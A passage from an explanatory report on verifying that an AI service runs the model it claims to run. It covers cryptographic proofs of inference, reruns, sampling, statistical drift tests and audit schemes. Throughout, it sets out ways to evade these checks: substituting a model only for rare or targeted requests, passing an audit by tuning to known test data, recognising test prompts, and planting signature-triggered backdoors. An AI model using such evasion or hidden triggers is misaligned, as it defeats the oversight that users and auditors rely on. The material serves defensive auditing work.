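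Researchers then moved on to small language models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved inference for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in less than 25 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial proof of concept for a single token. DeepProve proves every token of an answer, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

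*NANOZK*, another 2026 paper, reports proofs in 43 seconds for "GPT-2 scale" models. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of published results by the technology company noze, found that this time includes setup and covers only one component of one layer. *NANOZK* measures complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers, and its figure for a width of 768 is a projection.

The table gives the conditions for each figure. The abstracts of the 2025 paper and the two 2026 papers report speeds but not the hardware used, so the rows don't form a ranking.

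| System | Model | Hardware | Conditions | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | Commodity hardware | One training step, one image, highest precision tested | 328 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Not in abstract | One token | Under 25 seconds | Not in abstract |
| NANOZK (2026) | Part of a GPT-2-scale layer | Not in abstract | Includes setup | 43 seconds | 0.023 seconds |
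| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | Not in abstract | Every token of the answer | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | Not in abstract | Every token of the answer | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One NVIDIA H100 GPU | Company's alpha result; one sequence of 16,000 tokens | 53 tokens a second | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
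| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 and 24 processor cores | Up to 1,024 tokens; weights compressed to 4 bits | 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds |

#### Attestable's claim

Three mathematicians founded Attestable, an Israeli start-up, in 2025. According to Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, the company aims to let AI laboratories and governments prove to each other how they run their systems. When Attestable announced its funding in August 2026, it wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem.

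The company's technical post was more careful. As noze reports, it called the benchmarks alpha results and said that it converts the matrix multiplications to 8-bit whole numbers. The post didn't name the proof system, analyze its soundness or include anything an outsider could rerun. Attestable had still not published its code in November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The speed may be real, but without an independent test it is weak evidence about what a user could rely on.

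#### FlashProve

Anthropic's FlashProve is easier to assess because its code is public. The company's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect when a routing service or an attacker has secretly substituted a different model. Anthropic and its university partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

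According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The user downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof of about 19 MB with each request of 1,024 tokens. At 50 such requests a day, a user would download almost a gigabyte of proofs daily. Checking each proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on a single thread, and doesn't require a GPU.

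The developer does most of the extra computing. FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a standard program for running models, needed for the same text. A developer that proved everything would need dozens of extra GPUs for each one it uses now. FlashProve is still much faster than earlier methods. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) put the best proofs at thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, which FlashProve can do in about nine seconds.

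At these prices, a developer might prove only the answers that somebody disputes. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs make the most sense for audits on demand. A hospital that suspected a secret change could ask for a proof of one answer, which would take the developer a few seconds on a GPU.

A developer can prove which model produced an answer only if it originally generated that answer in a provable way. FlashProve requires whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token, while chatbots generally use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched FlashProve's version of the model at every token. The mismatches occurred because the two kinds of arithmetic gave different results, not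 because anyone had substituted another model. A looser check can accept some tokens that are not the top choice, but it proves less.

FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than in a real conversation, and to *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their network for each token. Anthropic warns that the time needed to create a proof could leak information about the weights. It describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact and has not announced any plan to use FlashProve for Claude.

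Users also have to trust the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its method is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They wrote one checker in Lean and a faster one in C++, and both gave the same result on every test proof. The formal guarantee doesn't cover the C++ checker, which people would normally use, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly.

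Such mistakes can let a valid-looking proof support a false statement. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's prover code to produce a proof of a better quantum circuit than Google's, though it had made no such advance. Google has since fixed the bugs, and its own scientific claim was unaffected.

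### Rerunning answers

Recomputation avoids most of this expense. A checker who has the weights runs the model again on a user's question and compares the result with the answer the user received. With an open model, anyone with enough hardware can do this. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the weights to an auditor or a public authority, with the same risk of theft as in escrow. The checker should first compare the weights with the public commitment. Otherwise, the developer could hand over the slanted weights it secretly uses, and every answer would match.

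Rerunning an unmodified model on the same input can produce a different answer, even with all randomness turned off. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps four significant digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

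*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists several things that change the order or rounding of calculations on GPUs, including the type of chip, the version of NVIDIA's software and the way an operator divides a model among several chips. The number of other requests the machine is processing can also matter. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may be different.

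*Deterministic inference* removes the problem by fixing the order of the calculations, whatever else the machine is doing. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published code for this in September 2025, though it makes inference somewhat slower. The checker and the developer would still need compatible hardware and software. Whole-number arithmetic also solves the problem, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. If developers adopted either approach, as Tang's plan for identity hashes requires, a checker could insist on identical text and treat any difference as a fault.

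#### Checks with a tolerance

Until then, a checker has to decide how much difference to accept. Pal and colleagues measured such differences for both unaltered and altered models. They gave models thousands of random three-token sequences, recorded the *logits* (the scores a model assigns to every possible next token), and added up the differences between the scores from two runs. The table shows the largest difference they report for an unaltered model and the smallest for each alteration.

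| Comparison | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different numbers of simultaneous requests | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| One extra training step on one text | 471 | 1,090 |
| Slightly simplified weights | 833 | 7,223 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |

Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which is far from the values for both groups. The gap is encouraging because it makes even a single training step detectable. But the altered models in these tests had only one to three billion parameters, and the sequences were very short. A developer that knew the threshold might also look for a change that stayed below it.

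A full record of logits would be too large to keep for every conversation. Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC to make the record smaller. Here the developer is the *provider*, whoever runs the model, and the check has four steps:

1. While the model answers, the provider takes its last *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the model calculates the logits.
2. It keeps only the largest values and their positions, because rounding disturbs small values the most.
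3. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The full hidden states would take 262 kilobytes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.
4. The checker runs the model over the same text, finds the largest values again and accepts the record if the differences are small enough.

The checker can work up to 100 times faster than the provider because it already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens together, while the provider's model has to generate them one at a time. In tests with three models and thousands of answers, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

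These results don't cover a developer that writes a slanted answer with a secret model, runs the advertised model over that answer, and submits the record from the second run. The record would pass because it depends only on the finished text and the model that processes it. The advertised model did process that text, even though it would not have generated it.

A checker therefore also has to test whether the advertised model would have written the answer. If the model always picks the most likely token, the checker can compare each token with the model's first choice. With random sampling, the provider can claim that an unlikely token came up by chance. DiFR, a method published in 2025, has the provider and the checker use the same random seed, so the checker can predict almost every token and measure how far the provider's choices depart from its predictions.

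### How many answers to check

The checker doesn't need to rerun everything. Suppose it reruns a randomly chosen share q of all answers, and the developer altered m of them. Each altered answer escapes with probability 1 − q, so all of them escape with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

With q = 1% and m = 300, P is about 95%. The next table gives P for other values.

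| Altered answers | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so sampling is effective against rare changes in a large service. Fable 5's hidden limit, at 0.03% of traffic, would have altered 300 answers a day in a service with a million daily requests. A checker that reran 1% of one day's requests would have had a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer.

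Sampling is much weaker against a change aimed at one customer. If a developer slanted 20 answers to a single ministry, rerunning 1% of all the service's answers would have only an 18% chance of catching it. If the ministry had half of its own answers rerun, it would almost certainly find at least one of the 20.

The formula assumes that a rerun always recognises an altered answer. If it does so only half the time, q is effectively 0.5%, and the 95% falls to 78%. Reruns can also raise false alarms. At 10,000 reruns a day, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce ten accusations a day against an honest developer.

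The developer must not know in advance which answers the checker will choose, or it could behave well only on those. It must also be unable to edit the answers afterwards. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system, IMMACULATE, that links all the answers in a chain of hashes and attaches proofs to a random sample. This would also work for reruns, and users could compare their own copies of the answers with the chain.

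Rerunning answers takes much less computation than proving them, even for a sample. Proving 1% of requests at FlashProve's overhead would add roughly 72% to 94% to the developer's GPU time for processing text, while rerunning 1% of answers adds about 1% at most. But to rerun an answer, the checker has to read the user's conversation, which may include questions about health or legal problems. Users can check a zero-knowledge proof themselves, so nobody else needs to see the exchange. Running the checker inside a trusted execution environment would protect privacy better, but it would again require trusting the hardware.

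### Prompts, filters and the choice of model

A proof covers only what its statement includes, so x in the statement above has to be the entire input that reached the model. A programmer who wrote that entire input can check the proof against her own copy, and the check would fail if the provider had secretly added an instruction.

Each method that Anthropic listed for Fable 5's hidden limit changes either the input or the calculation, so any of them would have made the proof fail. Anthropic could still have sent the weakened answers without proofs, so the programmer's software would need to reject any answer that lacked one.

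ChatGPT users don't see the system prompt, so they don't have the whole of x. The developer could put the prompt among the secrets instead. It would publish a second commitment, d, to the prompt s, and prove that

H(W, r) = c, H(s, t) = d and M(s + x, W) = y

Here t is the prompt's own salt, and s + x means the prompt followed by the user's message. Users would learn that the answer came from the committed prompt without learning the prompt itself. They could then check a public log for changes to d.

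The developer would also have to prove the calculations of its filters, which are often neural networks themselves, and prove that a committed rule sent the request to this model. FlashProve does neither, and its limit of 1,024 tokens leaves little room for a long system prompt. A checker that recomputes outputs can cover filters and routing more easily, because it can run the filters and the router itself if the developer hands them over along with the weights.

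Neither method shows that the committed model is good. If a developer slanted the model's weights before publishing the commitment, every later proof and rerun would still be valid. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) offer a partial remedy in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*. Their method ties a test score to a particular hidden model, as the audits of Schnabl and colleagues do, but uses a mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware. A developer can still build a model that passes a certified audit and misbehaves on other questions.

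ZKAudit covers an earlier step, proving that the weights came from training on a committed set of data. An outsider could then ask for a proof that the data left out a certain book. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that this does not protect against poisoned data, which someone has altered to give the model a hidden flaw. They produced proofs of training only for small models. A basic audit of a flower classifier cost $108, and a more thorough audit of the film recommender, which involved training it twice, cost $8,456.

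## Detecting a change from outside

Commitments, attestation, proofs and reruns all depend on the developer's cooperation. Users can test a service without that cooperation by sending it prompts and comparing the answers with another set. Chatbots often answer the same question in different words, so one changed reply is weak evidence of a change in the system. A useful test compares many answers and estimates whether both sets came from the same *distribution*, meaning that each possible answer had the same probability of appearing in one set as in the other.

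### False alarms and power

Suppose a hospital asks an assistant the same yes-or-no question about two drugs 100 times in March and 100 times in June, and gets 80 yeses in March and 65 in June. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the hospital can run a *permutation test*. It splits all 200 answers at random into two groups of 100, notes the gap in yeses, and repeats this thousands of times. A gap of 15 or more would appear in about 3% of the random splits. This percentage is the *p-value*, and researchers usually treat a value below 5% as a sign of a real difference.

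A test's *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it flags a service that has not changed. With a 5% cut-off, this rate is about 5%. The test's *power* is the probability that it flags a service that has changed. If the assistant's true rate of yeses had fallen from 80% to 65%, the hospital's test would have a power of about 60%, so it would miss the change about four times in ten. With 400 answers from each month, the power would be over 99%.

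A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but also makes a test less likely to detect a real change. Frequent testing makes a stricter cut-off hard to avoid, because hourly tests of an unchanged service with a 5% cut-off would raise about 440 false alarms a year.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) was an early and much-publicised comparison using ordinary benchmarks. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks, including mathematics, medical exams and opinion surveys. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. The researchers attributed GPT-4's drop partly to a weaker response to prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

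In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to headlines that ChatGPT was getting stupider. They distinguished capability from behaviour, since a model can have an ability and not show it in response to a particular prompt. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that all 500 numbers in the study's mathematics test were prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. They were apparently criticising an earlier version of the study, because its abstract now covers both kinds of number.

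In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded there was no evidence of lost capability, though users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was improving or declining.

This objection is strong against the headlines but matters less for detecting secret updates. A model that switches from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite" has changed, even if its underlying ability has not, and software that relied on its old answers could break. However, the study didn't uncover a secret change, because OpenAI had labelled the two versions as different.

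Chen and colleagues also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when they repeated a question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives their figures as 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference in answers between two dates is evidence of a change only if it clearly exceeds this ordinary variation.

### Testing against a trusted copy

With an open model, a tester can run the published weights on her own computer and compare the results with a hosting company's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a formal comparison of two distributions. The test, MET, calculates

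MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from one service, y and y′ are two from the other, k counts the positions where two answers have the same token, and E means the average. If both services run the same model in the same way, answers from different services match as often as answers from the same service, and the result is close to zero. A permutation test shows whether a larger value could be due to chance.

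Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test, RUT, that needs only one answer per prompt from the service:

1. The tester sends the service 100 ordinary prompts, once each.
2. Her own copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times.
3. She scores every answer by how far down her copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be.
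4. For each prompt, she notes where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. If they bunch together, the service is probably running a different model.

The next table shows how well both tests detected hidden changes. Each score is the test's power averaged over every share of altered answers, from none to all. A score of about 0.05 is no better than the false-alarm rate. Several rows involve *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run.

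| Hidden change | RUT | MET |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral with a jailbreaking system prompt | 0.895 | 0.802 |
| Llama quantised to 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Gemma quantised to 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama quantised to 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Gemma quantised to 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The first row most closely matches the changes to Grok's system prompt in February and May 2025. But a jailbreaking prompt affects a model's answers on almost every subject, so a single added line about one politician would probably be much harder to find.

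Tests of this kind can also flag harmless differences. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on Hugging Face's service, MET flagged it every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. After the researchers restored the space, MET flagged Mistral in only about a fifth of trials.

### Quantisation, mixing and random variation

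In 2025, tests that examine only a model's answers looked weak against a dishonest host. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates several methods for detecting when a company substitutes a cheaper model, and identifies three main difficulties.

Quantisation changes a model's answers very little. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell the answers of four original models from those of their quantised versions, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks hardly helped to tell the versions apart either. On a test of general knowledge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%.

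A host can also substitute only some of the answers. When an 8-bit model wrote 20% of them, MET detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is roughly its false-alarm rate. A more careful host could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

The third difficulty is that honest services differ from one another, which also complicates reruns. Cai and colleagues compared several hosts' answers with answers from their own copies of the models, using settings that always pick the most likely token. Across 100 prompts, the full outputs never matched exactly.

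They concluded that no software-only test could reliably catch a determined adversary, and that trusted execution environments offered the strongest protection. In their tests on one NVIDIA H100 chip running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, confidential computing reduced total output by about 3% when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one. This is encouraging compared with the slow processor-based enclave that Schnabl and colleagues built, though a model that needs many chips may lose more speed.

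### Better tests in 2026

Newer tests are much better at detecting the substitution of one model for another. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed theirs to tolerate the different settings that honest hosts choose, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. The tester sends 200 prompts and uses her own copy of the model to score how surprising each answer is:

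z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token in the answer, s measures how unlikely the token is under the copy, H is the average value of s expected under the copy, and σ² is the usual variation in s. The tester then finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero on average, which removes most differences that affect the whole batch. She counts the answers that still score above 3. An honest host may produce a few of these, so she flags the service only if the count exceeds a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The thresholds in the main tests were between five and eight answers out of 200.

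Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. These results come from TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that developed the test.

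The test performed worst in a setting much like a quiet update. Mei and colleagues mixed in long answers from the previous release of the same model, served on the developer's own platform. Even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers, they detected it at most 7% of the time.

#### Obscure facts as fingerprints

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a copy of the weights. It compares answers from a company that resells access to a model with answers from the developer's official API. The questions ask for facts so obscure, such as the length of a minor river, that different models tend to give different answers. A model may repeat the same wrong figure every time, which makes that figure a good fingerprint.

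The tester asks the official model to suggest hundreds of these facts and keeps only the questions it answers consistently. She then asks those questions again to measure how often its answers change, which was 4.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. If the reseller's answers differ from the official ones significantly more often than that, she flags the reseller.

In tests with 16 models, Fang and colleagues caught all 155 substitutions that could have benefited a reseller, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. They also tested 28 models on six resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude models. On one platform, answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official answers 47.9% of the time. The researchers warn that a flag shows an inconsistency but not its cause.

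Partial substitution was harder to detect. The method reached a power of 95% only when the reseller diverted at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. The method is also meant to give the same result whatever system prompt a reseller adds. This helps to identify the model, but it means a newly slanted system prompt would probably go unnoticed.

#### Why the results for MET differ

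These two studies disagree sharply about MET. Fang and colleagues found that it caught all 60 substitutions in one set of trials but also flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials. Mei and colleagues found that neither MET nor RUT ever detected a 10% substitution. The results probably differ mainly because the teams counted different things as normal. Fang and colleagues varied the system prompts and temperatures, and MET flagged those changes as signs of another model. Mei and colleagues raised the threshold enough to allow for such honest variation, which left MET with no power to detect substitutions.

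A high detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate for realistic services. Passing a test is also weak evidence that a service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used MET to compare unofficial resellers with official services, and it warns against treating a pass as certification because MET covers only the sampled answers.

#### Cai and colleagues' conclusion today

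The 2026 results weaken Cai and colleagues' argument when a host swaps in a clearly different model. They do little to address quantisation, which Mei and colleagues count among the legitimate configurations. A host may also still recognise the tests. Fang and colleagues make this harder by using new questions that look ordinary, but they don't claim security against a host that can identify all of them. Attestation still works better against an adversary who knows the test.

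### Closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a trusted copy of the weights behind ChatGPT or Claude, so users can't apply RUT or API-TAIL to them. Fang and colleagues treat the developer's API as genuine, so a secret update by the developer would become part of the standard for judging resellers. To check the developer, an outsider has to compare the service's current behavior with its past behavior.

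Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made this cheap enough to do every hour. Some services can return the *log probabilities* of the most likely next tokens, which show how strongly the model favoured each one. The tester repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records these numbers. They vary slightly between identical requests, so she averages them over two periods and calculates

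S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of different tokens. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. A one-letter prompt is often enough because retraining or quantising a model usually changes weights throughout the model, which slightly affects its response to every prompt.

In laboratory tests on models with up to eight billion parameters, the method detected changes as small as one step of training. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly tests would cost 14 cents a year with this method, compared with $146 with MET.

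Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 model services from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three were on open models, which users might expect to be especially stable. One was on Grok 4, and none were on OpenAI's 19 services. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

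Chauvin and colleagues flagged no changes at OpenAI, but this is only moderate evidence that OpenAI changed nothing, because their test could have missed smaller changes. To avoid false alarms in real use, they flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, a much stricter rule than in the laboratory.

The companies also control whether this method works. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there. It didn't impose the same minimum on its own API.

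In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a later method that works without log probabilities. They look for prompts where two or more tokens tie as the model's most likely output. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so the tester only has to track how often each token appears. They found such prompts for most of the services they tested, and the method cost a thirtieth as much as existing ones. It could therefore extend cheap monitoring to closed models that return only text.

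The table sets out the reference that each test needs.

| Test | Reference | What one test needs | Can it check a closed model's developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MET | Any second set of answers | 100 to 250 answers from each side | Yes, against the service's own past |
| RUT | A local copy of the model | 100 answers | No |
| API-TAIL | A local copy of the model | 200 answers | No |
| KBF | The developer's official API | 105 to 681 questions for the first 16 models | Not as designed |
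| Log-probability tracking | The service's own past | 24 one-token answers from each period | Yes, if it returns log probabilities |
| Tied-token prompts | The service's own past | Short answers to specially chosen prompts | Yes |

#### What a flagged change means

Comparing a system's current answers with its earlier ones won't reveal a bias that was there from the start, and neither will a log of changes. A test that compares each day's answers only with the previous day's can also miss a gradual change, so testers should keep the system's oldest answers as well.

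When a test flags a change, the outsider still doesn't know what caused it. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* describes a public agency that tests a model on Friday and gets materially different answers on Monday. The cause might be an update, an alias that now points to another version, a revised safety policy, different access to tools, random variation or a mistake in the agency's own test. Chauvin and colleagues likewise can't distinguish a new model from a change in the servers. They argue that companies should disclose either one if it affects the answers.

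*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But OpenAI could point that name to an updated version, so the result doesn't by itself show a broken promise.

A public log would make such findings much more useful. If a monitor flagged a change on 3 June and the log had an entry for that day, users could ask whether the disclosed change explained the difference. If the log had no entry, the developer would have to explain the gap. Without a log, outsiders have to search release notes, which may omit small changes.

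Developers could also help auditors without giving them constant access to their servers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an auditor assigns each model a secret set of words, which the model then uses slightly more often in its reasoning summaries. The auditor can later check a summary for the pattern. The check doesn't certify the answer, because a developer could use one model for the summary and another for the answer. The method is also designed to detect switches between model families or sizes, so it may miss an update to the same model.

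### A change in 0.03% of requests

Mei and colleagues tested substitution rates as low as 5%. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, less than a hundredth of that rate. If a tester sends representative requests, the sampling formula for reruns also gives her chance of getting at least one altered answer. For an audit of 200 requests, that chance is 1 − 0.9997²⁰⁰, or about 6%, and for 1,000 requests it is 26%. She would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance, which would take nearly 14 months at one request an hour.

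Even this assumes a perfect detector, which would recognise a single altered answer and never raise a false alarm. Real tests need many altered answers to distinguish tampering from ordinary variation. API-TAIL's thresholds allow an honest service five to eight unusual answers in every 200, so it could produce a hundred or more in 10,000 requests. The tester should expect three altered answers in that many requests, too few to notice among the others.

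Tests that compare averages are even worse at detecting rare changes, because the number of requests they need grows roughly with the square of the change's rarity. A test that needed 200 requests to detect a change affecting 10% of answers would need about 22 million to detect one affecting 0.03%.

The requests also have to be representative of real traffic, which outsiders can't see. Zhu and colleagues drew many of their prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. That collection is a reasonable substitute for general use, but it may contain very little about building frontier AI models. If none of a tester's prompts were about the affected subject, she could send millions and find nothing. Sending the letter "x" would not detect a filter that weakened answers on only one topic, because the model's response to "x" would stay the same.

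A tester who suspects that a change affects a particular subject is much more likely to find it. If the change affects half of all requests on that subject, five such requests give her a 97% chance of getting at least one altered answer, though she still has to recognise it. A hospital that regularly repeats its own drug questions may therefore catch a change that a general auditor would miss. This works only for changes tied to a subject that somebody thinks to test, and not for a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because testers have no clue what phrase to try.

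## Why a fixed model can still break its rules

Suppose every tool described so far works perfectly. A developer has committed to its whole system, independent witnesses have signed the log, and each answer comes with a valid proof. A hospital then knows for certain that the assistant it uses in June is the one it tested in March, but it still doesn't know whether the assistant follows its published rules.

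The rules in a conventional program can often be read directly in its code. If a bank's payment software contains the line "if amount > 10,000, require a second signature", anyone who reads code can find the rule and work out what will happen to a payment of 10,001. A matching hash shows that the program, and therefore the rule, has not changed. A hash can also show that a language model's weights have not changed, but the weights are numbers in which nobody can look up a rule such as "do not flatter the user".

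Engineers therefore rely largely on tests, and a fixed model can behave well in the tests and badly elsewhere.

### From the audit to ordinary use

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines audits that, like the method of South and colleagues, use a zero-knowledge proof to show how a hidden, committed model scored on test data. The paper shows that such a model could pass with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but score under 30% on fresh data from the same source.

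The model stayed the same and really did score over 99%, and nobody had to break the cryptography. But the company in this scenario had seen the audit data before it committed to a model, like a student who sees the exam paper in advance. In an example from Luck and colleagues, an insurer that saves money by refusing claims could pass an accuracy audit and then wrongly refuse many of the claims it received. They also tested fairness audits, where a model could treat men and women almost equally on the audit data but almost as unequally as possible in use.

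The main experiments used decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary, so the figures don't predict how far a chatbot's score would fall. But the problem doesn't depend on the type of model, because a proof about one set of questions covers only those questions.

Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published audit schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Three had no protection. The other three would be vulnerable if auditors used public test data, an option their designers had suggested. Even the three schemes that resisted the attack proved nothing about customers' past queries or questions outside the audit.

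The remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random.
3. The company proves how the committed model performs on them.

The company can't tailor a model to cases that the auditor hasn't yet chosen. The auditor can also calculate how much the result says about other cases from the same source. Suppose she wants an error rate of at most 5% and allows a margin δ of 2 percentage points, so she passes any model that gets at most 7% of n cases wrong. A model whose true error rate exceeds 9% then passes with a probability of at most

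2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases, this is about 0.07%. Halving the margin to 1 point would take 40,000 cases for the same confidence.

This remedy would take a lot of work for AI assistants. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data or reuses data that the company has largely seen. Developers usually report scores on public benchmarks. An assistant that changed every week would need new test cases each time, and somebody would have to grade the answers.

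Even a perfect audit of this kind measures only a model's average error rate, so it can't protect the person whose request is one of the rare ones on which the model misbehaves. A model that misbehaves on one request in a million would almost certainly pass, and correctly, because its error rate is tiny.

### Hidden conditions

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test will find. They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. It could sell this service to applicants.

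Their first theorem assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that a computer can evaluate easily but can't feasibly reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a developer can replace any training procedure with one that plants a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by sending inputs to the model. In the proof, the backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, and seeing some of these inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

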